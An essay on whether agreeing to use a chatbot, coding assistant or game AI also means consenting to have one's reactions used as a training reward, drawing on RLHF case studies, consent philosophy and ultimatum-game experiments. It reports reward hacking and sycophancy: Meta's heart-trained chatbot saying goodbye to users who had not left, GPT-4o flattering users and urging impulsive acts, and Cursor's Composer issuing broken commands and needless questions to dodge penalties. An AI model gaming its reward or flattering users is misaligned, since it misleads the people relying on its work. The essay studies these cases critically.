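# Consent to use an AI system and consent to be its training signal

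## How a user's reaction becomes a training signal

Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants and AI game characters often record how people respond to these systems and use the records to train later versions. Tapping a thumbs-up or just continuing to talk can become a training signal, which is a recorded human reaction converted into a score and used to train a model to produce some outputs more often. Users have agreed to use the service, usually by accepting its terms. Whether that agreement also covers training on their reactions depends partly on what happens to a reaction after the user gives it.

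For example, a woman pastes a cover letter she has written into a chatbot and asks whether it is ready to send. The chatbot replies that the letter is warm and confident, and wishes her luck. She taps the heart under the reply and closes the window.

### From the button to the weights

The company's software logs the conversation and whether the user tapped the heart. A later step labels the reply 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not, then adds the reply and its label to a large table. The company uses this table to train a reward model, which predicts how a person would react to a new output. The reward model takes in a conversation and a possible reply and returns a number, here the estimated chance of a heart. Training the AI system requires scores for enormous numbers of replies that no user has seen, and the reward model supplies them.

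Those scores are used in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries various actions, each action earns a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make well-rewarded actions more likely. For a chatbot, the action is writing a reply. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a loop in which the model writes replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. After many rounds, the company tests the result and, if satisfied, releases it to all users, so the woman's tap very slightly changes how the chatbot answers other people.

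The optimization target is the quantity a model is trained to increase. In this example, it is the predicted chance that a user taps the heart. That differs from the quality of advice about cover letters, though the two will often be correlated.

Explicit feedback is a reaction that the user gives on purpose, such as tapping a heart, pressing a thumbs-up button or choosing between two answers. Implicit feedback is a reaction that software infers from behavior, such as continuing the chat, accepting a suggestion or coming back the next day. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) explains that implicit feedback is commercially attractive because explicit feedback requires users to interrupt what they are doing. It also identifies the lack of definite negatives in implicit data as a weakness. Someone who leaves without a word may have disliked the answer or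 may have got what she came for.

### Meta's Love Reactions

The fullest public account of the process comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of the company's chatbot, Meta AI, on "Love Reactions", the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply by holding a finger on it. (They call the heart an implicit signal. Since the user gives it on purpose, it is explicit feedback in the more usual sense.)

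The company could have used other signals, including thumbs up and thumbs down, whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the user's next message, and whether the user returns the next day. It chose hearts because it had enough of them, their meaning seemed clear, and they correlated with long-term use of the product. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may well both tap more hearts and return more often. Retention also measures the product's success, and only indirectly the user's benefit.

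About one message in a thousand receives a heart. To get a usable dataset, Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the reply and the label. They labeled the 900,000 replies without a heart as zeros, so a person who never touches the button can still supply labels.

The resulting reward model, called P[Love], scored a reply that had received a heart above one that had not about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in the rate of hearts. But it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it gave high scores to encouragement, emotional warmth and farewells.

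Besides users' heart reactions, Meta used two reward models built from expert annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It kept the helpfulness weight at 0.7 and the safety weight at 0.3, and set the weight on P[Love] to 0 in a baseline version, 0.1 in a "moderate" one and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one.

An invented calculation shows why such a weight matters. Suppose the chatbot can give the woman with the cover letter either a critical reply, which points out that her second paragraph repeats the first and that she has misspelled the employer's name, or the flattering reply she received. The critical reply scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for predicted approval, while the flattering reply scores 0.7 for both. The replies are equally safe, so we can leave safety out of the total, which is 0.7 times helpfulness plus the approval weight times predicted approval.

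| Weight on approval | Critical reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

When the weight passes 0.175, the ranking flips and training favours the reply that leaves the misspelling in. The company has changed only that weight, while the replies and the user are the same. Meta had to make the same kind of trade-off, but its procedure was more complicated than a single sum because it pursued the three goals on separate sets of prompts. Real heart probabilities are also far smaller than these.

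Han and colleagues then ran a live test, randomly assigning users to one of the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% over the baseline with the moderate version and by 28% with the aggressive one, from 0.1% of replies to 0.128%. The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller one is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to nearly 19%. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user can send many.

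Alongside the gains, average helpfulness scores fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, and the rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% to a little under 13% in both. The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Training also led to reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the designers did not intend. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% and 2.8% in the two heart-trained versions, both of which asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who had not left. People tend to tap the heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one.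 Training therefore rewarded farewells, although users had meant something like "thanks, I'm done" when they tapped the heart.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar signal affected many more people through ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's standard model, on Friday, April 25, 2025. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, explained that the company withdrew the update because the model had become overly flattering and agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. The company attributed this to having "focused too much on short-term feedback".

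A second post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. This evidence does not show that the thumbs data alone caused the problem, because the same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not publish a test that separates the effects. The account is consistent with the cover-letter example, where the weight on approval grows relative to everything else.

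OpenAI also used user reactions later, when deciding whether to launch the update. It tested the update on a small number of users, looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and their patterns of use, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the user signals and later described this as the wrong call. The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that the favoured version won its tests because users returned more often. If a company uses return visits to choose between finished versions of a model, those visits affect the model everyone receives, even if they are never used in training.

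OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. A user who pressed thumbs-up on a kind answer that spring could not easily have known that doing so would help make the chatbot more agreeable to other people.

### Training on live behaviour

Several newer systems learn from ordinary use, without requiring anyone to press a heart or a thumb. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains the feature on these acceptances and rejections. In its simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 −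 p), or p − 0.25, so training pushes the model to make a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%.

Cursor scored Tab's suggestions directly from the programmer's keypress, without a reward model. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a new version and gather the data for the next training step in an hour and a half to two hours. The version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, which is plausibly what programmers want.

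By March 2026 Cursor was applying the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could ship an improved version as often as every five hours. In live tests, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Reward hacking also appeared. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because these never earned a negative reward. Later it began asking needless clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The company found both faults and corrected the reward. Jackson and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring and argue that real users with work to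 do are harder to fool than a simulated test. That seems right for code, which either runs or does not. It is less reassuring for companionship or advice, where users may enjoy what has gone wrong or be slow to notice it.

Meta has gone furthest in using conduct as a signal in social chat. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 generations of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with user engagement as the stated goal. They built models to predict five user signals: a love reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. They used only the thumbs-up and the continuation, to help select replies to train on. In week-long tests, engagement rose by up to 8.8% on the company's measure of breadth and 19.4% on its measure of depth, but user signals explain only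 part of these gains because annotators' preferences remained the main reward. Still, a person who answered a character within ten minutes produced a label without doing anything that looked like giving feedback.

A user's next message can serve as a grade. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for personal assistants in which a judging model reads whatever the user says next and scores the previous answer +1, −1 or 0. Asking the same question again counts as dissatisfaction. The experiments on personal assistants used simulated users, so they show that the technique can work but provide little evidence of how people would react to it.

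Researchers disagree about how useful such data are. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted feedback from two public collections of chat logs and found that its content improved models on short, human-designed questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the evaluation is at fault. They had models revise flawed answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. An AI judge comparing the two revisions often rated the one that left the problem in place higher. These figures cover repairs to single answers, not training on complaints in bulk, and on the real conversations the automatic check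 of whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators. They still suggest that companies have good reason to want the data. For a model that a company serves to everyone, it also matters how widely a complaint applies. A filtering model classified only 48% of the real complaints as holding for all users who might ask the same question, while the rest, like a request to make a recipe vegan, reflected what one person wanted.

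### Three roles of one user

In all of these cases the user is a party to the exchange. The woman came for an answer about her letter and gets one. If the company trains a model on her letter and messages, she is also the author of text that the model learns to imitate. She may also supply the score that the model is trained to raise.

The same log can feed all of these uses, which makes them easy to confuse. In March 2026, GitHub, which runs the coding assistant Copilot, announced that from April 24 it would train on interaction data from individual subscribers unless they opted out. A single setting covers both authorship, such as the comments and documentation users write, and reactions, such as the suggestions they accept or modify and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

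When a programmer accepts a suggestion from Cursor Tab, the model has generated the text and the programmer contributes only the acceptance. Objections to training on people's writing, such as the worry that a model will repeat a private passage or compete with the writer, hardly apply to that acceptance. If using it for training is wrong, the reason must be what the reaction reveals, what the company does with it, or what the resulting model does to people like the programmer.

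Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, argue that chatbot users have become participants in the chatbots' development. They regard feedback buttons as a more active and voluntary way of taking part than appearing in a training dataset. But their analysis of ChatGPT's buttons, which drew on a 2023 survey of 526 users, found that the design encourages quick individual verdicts and discourages discussion. Pressing a button is voluntary, but that does not mean the user has volunteered to train anything. Calling her a volunteer is even less accurate when the label comes from a reply she left unmarked or a suggestion she accepted because she needed the code.

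Han and colleagues report that an internal review board judged the risk of the Love Reactions study minimal, and that Meta analysed the conversations under the platform's Terms of Service, with identifying details removed. Meta therefore relied on the permission users had given in order to chat. This raises the question of whether a person who agrees to chat with an AI system also permits the company to use her reactions to produce the score that the system is trained to increase.

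## What agreeing to chat or play covers

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A plumber who walks into a flat is trespassing unless the tenant invited him in. In *The Scope of Consent*, Manson describes consent as a power to make limited exceptions to one's rights. The tenant keeps her right to keep people out but waives it for one man and one kind of job, so she has not agreed to let in his cousin or to let him read her post.

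A dispute about consent can therefore concern whether someone consented or the scope of her consent, meaning the set of actions it makes permissible. The woman who asked a chatbot about her cover letter clearly consented to something, since she accepted the terms and typed her question. Nobody would accuse the company of wronging her by processing the letter to reply. Whether it may also log the heart she tapped, and train a model to earn more hearts, is a question about scope.

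The question matters only if the company would wrong her by doing this without permission, because an act requires someone's consent only if they have a claim against it. I assume for now that she has at least a modest claim over what the company does with her reactions.

### Three accounts of scope

Philosophers have written much more about what consent is than about what it covers. Tom Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent*, which shares its title with Manson's essay, is about what consent covers. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* divides the book's material into three accounts, each pairing a view of what consent is with a principle about its scope.

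The case of the woman with the cover letter can test all three. Suppose she clicked "I agree" without reading, the terms let the company train on her chats unless she opts out, and she has never thought about training. Real services work much like this. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says ChatGPT improves by training on people's conversations unless they opt out.

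On the mental account, consent is a state of mind. Its defenders argue that consent matters because it lets us control our own moral boundaries, and that we control them best if we can lift one simply by deciding to. The matching rule about scope is the Permissive Intention Principle, which says that an action falls within a person's consent if and only if she intends to release someone from the duty not to do it. The woman has no intentions about training, so training falls outside her consent. The terms of service matter only if they led her to form an intention. The company might reply that she formed a blanket intention to allow whatever the terms allowed. Some people may click with that intention, but most probably click to make the box go away, without intending to release anyone from a duty.

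On the successful communication account, she must intend to permit the act, and the company must also correctly interpret her as intending it. Its rationale is that she does not really control the company's conduct unless it acts because she consented. Training on her reactions meets neither condition, since she did not intend to permit it and nobody at the company understood her as intending to. The terms express only the company's side, and they never reached her.

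Dougherty rejects both accounts, largely because of cases in which a person's public words differ from their private thoughts. In Woodard's example, a host says "Please, bring your dog!" believing that the guest owns a golden retriever, but the guest owns a Labrador. The host intended to admit a golden retriever, yet the guest may bring the Labrador. This seems true even if the host privately wanted no Labradors.

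Dougherty's own view is the evidential account. A person consents by deliberately expressing her will, either by giving permission or by issuing a directive such as a request. This matters morally because the other party can point to it to justify what he did. Scope follows from the Due Diligence Principle, which Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes in full. An action falls within the consent that X gives to Y if and only if:

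- X has given consent and has not revoked it;
- the reliable evidence available to Y sufficiently supports the interpretation that X intends her behaviour to apply to that action;
- the evidence Y would have after making the checks he owes X also supports it.

Evidence counts as reliable if both parties must reasonably accept that it is relevant to the interpretation. It can include conventions, past dealings and what Y knows about X. How much evidence Y needs depends partly on how harmful a misunderstanding would be.

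The terms of service support the company's case most strongly on this account, because a public text with a click beneath it is evidence of what the user meant to allow. But Robinson (2022) writes that virtually all users click "I agree" without reading, and that the law treats the click as consent anyway, by asking whether a "reasonable person" would understand it that way. A company that knows this can hardly infer from the click that the user meant to accept the training clause. If it already shows users pop-ups, it can also ask them, just as Woodard's guest can ask if unsure about the dog. Training therefore probably falls outside the user's consent on this account as well.

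The accounts disagree about two other users. One has privately decided that the company may train on her reactions, but she has told nobody, and the service's terms never mention training. The other switches on a clearly worded setting that allows training on her chats and ratings, mistakenly believing that it sends crash reports.

| User | Mental account | Successful communication | Evidential account |
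|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked through, never thought about training | Outside | Outside | Probably outside |
| Privately willing, told nobody | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Switched on a clear setting by mistake | Outside | Outside | Probably inside |

### Objections to the evidential account

The user with the mistaken switch illustrates Woodard's first objection. For Dougherty, nobody consents by accident, because consent requires deliberate behaviour, yet on his view a person may have no control over the scope of her consent. This user chose to flip the switch but did not choose what that allowed. Woodard asks why control should matter so much for whether she consented and so little for what she consented to. Someone who thinks that intentions fix scope can describe the case at least as well by saying that she did not consent to training, but that the company did nothing blameworthy by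 relying on a clear setting.

Woodard also doubts that anyone could use the principle to settle a real dispute. The principle depends on what each side must reasonably accept as evidence, and Dougherty doesn't define "reasonable". A company could argue that users with strong views about training should have mentioned them, and a user could argue that the company should have asked. Both arguments are the kind of justification that is supposed to settle the dispute.

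Ichikawa's deeper objection is that Dougherty's principle makes evidence part of what determines the scope of consent, so new evidence can, strangely, widen consent that was given earlier. Suppose a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and his doctor cannot tell whether he means to allow a biopsy. If the doctor then looks into how the patient speaks and what medical terms he knows, the biopsy can come to fall within his consent although he has done nothing in the meantime. On the same principle, a chatbot company could survey its users in June, discover that most of them understood the training clause, and so extend the scope of the consent they gave by clicking in January.

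Ichikawa prefers to separate consent from the duty to check for it. In his example, a friend asks to use his yard and he says yes, but a passing train drowns out his words. He has still consented, so if the friend invites people over without double-checking, she is reckless about his property rights but does not violate them.

Ichikawa's view handles chat users better than Dougherty's principle does. The company cannot tell the rare user who read the training clause and meant to accept it from the many who did not read it. On Dougherty's principle, that uncertainty can defeat the careful reader's consent too. On Ichikawa's view, the careful reader consented and the others, including the woman with the cover letter, still did not. Ichikawa's view also implies that the company acted carelessly by training on all of them without finding out who had consented.

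### Why agreeing to chat is not agreeing to train

*Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (O'Neill, 2001) gives a more general reason for this result. O'Neill argues that consent is a propositional attitude, like belief or hope. We believe or consent to something under a description, and the attitude does not automatically carry over to other true descriptions of the same thing. A man can hope to meet his favourite novelist without hoping to meet his neighbour, even if his neighbour is that novelist. Philosophers call this referential opacity. O'Neill concludes that consent does not pass to the logical implications, the causal consequences or the more specific aspects of what a person agreed to. A patient who agrees to a genetic test has not consented to receiving the bad news if nobody has explained what a positive result would mean.

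The woman agreed to something like "I will ask this chatbot about my letter". She may also be supplying a training signal by chatting, but that is a different proposition, and she could accept the first while rejecting the second. Training is also further removed from what she agreed to than the medical consequences O'Neill discusses. A test can lead to bad news however considerate the doctor is, whereas a company can answer a question about a cover letter and then delete the log. If it trains on her reaction, it has chosen to do something further.

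The argument may prove too much. She also never agreed to receive a reply from a computer in Iowa, and nobody thinks the company needed her permission for that. Manson argues that agreeing to something is different from permitting it, and that people can permit a great deal they know nothing about. Manson's example is a patient who agrees to let a clinician take blood, not knowing that the syringe was made in Scotland. The patient has not agreed to the use of a Scottish syringe, but he has permitted it. If people could permit only what they knew about, no consent would ever work, since every action has countless features that nobody knows.

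Manson argues that a person consenting to an act needs to know only the descriptions under which it would otherwise breach a right. Clinicians may not puncture a patient's skin without consent, so the patient must know about the puncture. He need not know that the syringe was made in Scotland, because no rule forbids using Scottish goods. Likewise, the woman need not know where the computer is. Whether she must know that her reactions are being used depends on whether she has a right against that use. O'Neill's argument shows that she has not agreed to be a source of reward, but it cannot show that the company needed her to agree.

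Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that people can consent to the initial use of their data for training but cannot meaningfully consent to everything a model might later produce. Their example is a voice actor who records audiobooks for a speech system that could then make political endorsements in her voice. The worry is serious for voices, because the output can pass for the person. But consent in general cannot require people to foresee every result. Someone who lends a camera does not know what pictures the borrower will take. Manson calls all consent "broad" in this sense, and adds that broad consent still has limits. A donor to a biobank, which stores tissue samples for research, can permit studies that nobody has yet designed without permitting the biobank to give her data to insurers or the police. A user could similarly agree to let her reactions train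 future chatbots. The woman agreed to chat, which is a different kind of activity, so her consent does not cover training, however broad it is.

### The case for implied consent

A company could answer that most consent in daily life goes unspoken. When a customer points at an apple in a shop, everyone knows what she wants. Manson observes that all communication depends on such shared background, and that anyone who departs from it ought to say so. On the view that consent is a public act, a patient who secretly abhors Scottish goods, and could easily have said so but didn't, can't complain that the syringe was made in Scotland. The company could likewise argue that everybody knows online services learn from use. The user left the setting that would have stopped it alone and kept chatting for months, so it was up to her to raise any unusual objection.

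O'Neill thinks that appeals to tacit consent are "too capacious" because they suggest that people consent to whatever they do not actively protest against. People may stay silent because they have not noticed, or because they are idle, cynical or afraid of the consequences of objecting. This is a good objection in the case of people who never knew about the training, but a user who knows that the company trains on her chats, knows where to turn this off and leaves it on has plausibly consented by her conduct.

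The evidence on how many users are like her is mixed. Participants in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) broadly understood that training uses their data to improve models, but they were much less sure of the consequences, and some doubted that turning off training would stop the system from learning from them. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites work by Malki and colleagues, who found that people made little use of chatbots' privacy controls and that many had mistaken expectations about opting out of training. According to *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), many users may not know that providers can train on their chats, or that some offer an opt-out.

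The rules have also changed while people were using these systems. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that Anthropic's chatbot service had trained only on the chats of users who opted in, but that from late September 2025 it could train on everyone's chats unless they opted out. A user who understood the rules in July would have been wrong to rely on them in October.

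It is fairly common knowledge that chatbot companies use people's data, but much less widely known that they can train a model to get more of a particular reaction. On its page, OpenAI tells readers that sharing content makes its models "more accurate and better at solving your specific problems". A person could accept that without accepting that her approval might become an optimization target. Between people, a heart under a message usually means "I liked that" and is meant for the sender. A company that gives the heart a second use departs from that meaning, so the duty to announce departures from the shared background applies to it too.

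The company has a stronger case for consent when users press feedback buttons. Someone who presses thumbs-up is plausibly telling the company something, and a rating seems to have little purpose if the company can't learn from it. But Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training* explains that when a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may use the feedback to train its models. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) points out that this applies even to people who have opted out of training. Because they have already clearly refused, a single tap is weak evidence that they have changed their minds about a whole conversation, unless a notice at the button makes the exception plain.

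### How much a person has to understand

Another defence of the company is that critics ask for more precision than any consent can have. O'Neill herself later co-wrote *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (Manson and O'Neill, 2007), which argues that consent cannot be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better.

Ordinary people seem to agree with them up to a point. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* asked people to rate the validity of a woman's consent to donate eggs to research, from 1 to 7, with 7 the most valid. The average was 6.49 when she had received specific information, 5.79 when the information was broad and 4.87 when she had received none. People accepted broad consent but rated consent as more valid when the donor knew more. Donating eggs is more intimate than giving a thumbs-up,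 so these results may not apply to chat.

In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich argue that a person must understand only three things to consent: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. For the third, she and the other party must share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change.

In their example, a doctor asks Vincent whether she may insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines the thin needle used for blood tests, but she plans to use a much wider one. If he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he has consented to the wide one, even though he would have refused had he seen it. If he took it to mean only the thin kind, while she meant any medical needle, he has consented only to the thin kind. If he meant the thin kind and she meant specifically the wide one, he has consented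 to nothing.

The same test applies to "improve our services" as to "needle". A user who takes the phrase to cover anything that makes the product better has permitted training on her reactions, even if she has never heard of a reward model, but one who takes it to mean fixing faults has permitted at most that. This test is generous to companies, and one clear sentence that the user reads could meet it. The woman with the cover letter read no such sentence, so she and the company had no shared understanding about training. Her later conduct did not create one, because a person who leaves a reply unmarked does not think she is consenting to anything.

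Millum and Bromwich also hold that withholding information can invalidate consent by giving one person illegitimate control over another's decision, which is a separate problem from whether that person understands what they are agreeing to. A doctor exercises such control if she knows of a risk, has reason to think her patient would care about it and doesn't mention it. But if she doesn't mention that the lead researcher has a beard, and the patient turns out to be terrified of beards, his consent is still valid because she had no reason to think the beard was relevant. On this view, the validity of users' consent depends in large part on whether companies have reason to think that users care about becoming a training signal. Companies have some reason to think so, since people in a bargaining experiment played differently when told that their choices would train an AI.

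The validity of a user's consent matters even when the company has acted in good faith. Millum and Bromwich discuss a woman who agrees to lend a man her lawn blower because she mishears "blower" as "mower". The man does nothing wrong by taking it. But if he had asked to own the blower rather than borrow it, her invalid consent would give her grounds to ask for it back. The user who mistook the training switch for crash reports has similar grounds to ask the company to remove her data. The company may be unable to comply fully because, as Pistilli and Trevelin note, removing the influence of particular data from a trained model is very hard.

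### Learning from people in ordinary life

People learn from one another's reactions all the time without asking. Before a tournament game, a chess player goes through his opponent's published games, notices that she defends badly when short of time, and plans to steer for a complicated position. Nobody thinks he needed her permission. Perhaps she has no claim against people who study public games, or perhaps she waived it when she entered, because every entrant knows that rivals prepare and is free to do the same. But if the organizers secretly tracked her eye movements and gave the recordings to her rivals, she could fairly complain that she had agreed only to play chess.

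A shopkeeper does not need his customers' consent to notice which jokes they like and tell those more often. Anyone who talks to another person accepts that the other person will notice how they respond. Agreeing to chat with an AI system surely covers the equivalent, as when a chatbot stops joking after the user ignores two jokes in a row. Training goes further, because the company keeps a record of the chat and later uses it to change how the system talks to other people.

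Suppose the shop belongs to a chain that films customers' faces, scores their smiles and uses the scores to rewrite the script for cashiers at ten thousand tills. Many people who wouldn't mind what the shopkeeper does would expect the chain to ask permission. A defender of implied consent can reply that the chain does the same thing as the shopkeeper but remembers more, and that no single step between the two marks where permission ends. Even if that is true, some uses can still be clearly covered by the customer's implied consent and others clearly not.

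The paid rater is a clear case of consent. She compares pairs of answers for an hourly wage and knows that a company will train a model on her choices. On all three of Dougherty's accounts, this falls within the scope of her consent, even if she does not know which product will use the model. Her click may look the same as an ordinary user's tap, so the difference in permission must come from the agreement. But her consent to rate answers would not obviously cover the company also scoring how long she lingered over each one.

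In 2019, the game publisher Blizzard Entertainment did ask players before an AI system played against them. The AI company DeepMind had built AlphaStar, an agent that plays Blizzard's strategy video game StarCraft II, and wanted to test it against the public. According to Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, a pop-up window invited players to opt in to meeting AlphaStar in ranked matches in Europe, and they could change their answer at any time. AlphaStar played anonymously, so players who opted in knew they might face it but not when. This is the broad but limited consent that Manson describes. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a majority of players opted in. AlphaStar played 360 of these games, according to Vinyals's *Reporting Summary* (2019).

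AlphaStar did not learn from these matches. Blizzard said in its announcement that DeepMind would use them for research and to measure AlphaStar's performance, but not for training. The high rate of agreement therefore shows that many players were willing to play against AlphaStar, but not that they would have agreed to train it.

The human games that trained AlphaStar were 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, which Vinyals and colleagues took from anonymized collections that Blizzard distributed. The agent first learned to imitate these players. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind also gave some versions extra reward for following strategies sampled from human games, so the replays helped to determine what the system was rewarded for. It made sense to ask the opponents in particular, because a match against AlphaStar took up their time and could lose them ranking points, whereas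 a player would never notice what became of an anonymized replay. But the pop-up asked for agreement only to matches that did not change AlphaStar, and did not cover the use of replays to train it.

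## What people do when told that their choices train an AI

A fact is material if knowing it would change what a person agrees to or does. A company could treat training as a detail of how its service works, like the location of its computers, if people behaved the same way whether or not they knew an AI system was learning from them. But if knowing changes their behavior, a company that stays silent collects reactions from people who misunderstand what they are doing, and it can't claim it had no reason to think they would care.

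Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, of Washington University in St. Louis, have studied this question with the ultimatum game, a standard bargaining experiment. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split $10 with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject offers below about 30% of the total, such as $2, even though accepting would earn them more, so the game shows how much money they will give up rather than accept an unfair split.

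If an AI system is learning from the responder, rejecting the $2 still costs her $2, but it may also train the system to make better offers.

### Rejecting low offers to train a fairer AI

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes an online experiment in which 213 people each played 24 rounds as the responder, 12 with an AI as the proposer and 12 with another person. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. They told 110 randomly chosen players that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session. These players also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

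The players who knew they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than the other players did, but accepted fair offers about as often. Treiman and colleagues plot the acceptance rates without listing them, but their test statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. If we picked one player at random from each group, the one training the AI would be stricter roughly 60% of the time. Whether the proposer was an AI or a person made no detectable difference.

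These players had a selfish reason to reject unfair offers, because an AI that had learned to make better offers would pay them more in the later session, where the bonus rate was three times as high. In a second experiment, with 339 people, the researchers therefore told one group that only other participants would meet the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected them clearly more often than players who knew nothing about training. The gaps were larger than in the first experiment, between 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations. Both groups were also less willing to accept $4, which the researchers had classed as a fair offer.

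Treiman and colleagues point out that players who train an AI for others might still hope that others will do the same for them. TRIADS, the university institute that helped fund the work, describes another version of the study in which no participant would meet the trained AI. The results were very similar, which suggests that players were not mainly trying to raise anyone's earnings in a later session.

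*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Again, players who knew they were training an AI held out for fairer offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training. The researchers then invited players to repeat the task and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept holding out for fairer offers, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

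This persistence makes it harder to call training a material fact. A fact can change what people do without giving them a reason to do it, as a cold room can make diners hurry. If the players were strict only to teach the AI, they should have relaxed when the teaching stopped. In WashU's account, Kool cautions that the researchers did not ask about motives and that players "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The webcam picture in the 2023 experiments may also have affected the players, since people who feel watched may want to look principled. But someone who adopts a stricter standard for a good reason may keep to it after the reason has gone, so the players' persistence doesn't show that the training never mattered to them.

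Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, changed what the AI learned so that rejecting low offers could also reduce a player's later earnings. In these three experiments, players trained an AI to act as the responder, and in a later session either they or other participants would make offers to it. Suppose a player who will face the AI herself is offered $2 out of $10. If she accepts, she earns $2 and helps train the AI to accept $2. In the later session she can offer it $2 and keep $8, for a total of $10. If she rejects, she earns nothing now and helps train the AI to reject low offers. She may then have to offer it $5 and keep $5, for a total of $5.

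Players rejected unfair offers anyway, so the desire for more money does not explain their behaviour. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people who are training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation. They may be right, but someone could also decide after careful thought that an AI ought to refuse insulting offers, and be willing to give up money to train it to do so.

### Opting in without reading

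Players in the 2023 experiments saw the information about training in every round. Online services more often ask people to agree to something and leave the details for those who want them. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) tested a procedure closer to this to find out which part of a consent process changes people's behaviour. People who agree to training might differ from those who refuse, knowing that training is happening might be enough to change how people act, or people might act differently only after reading how it works.

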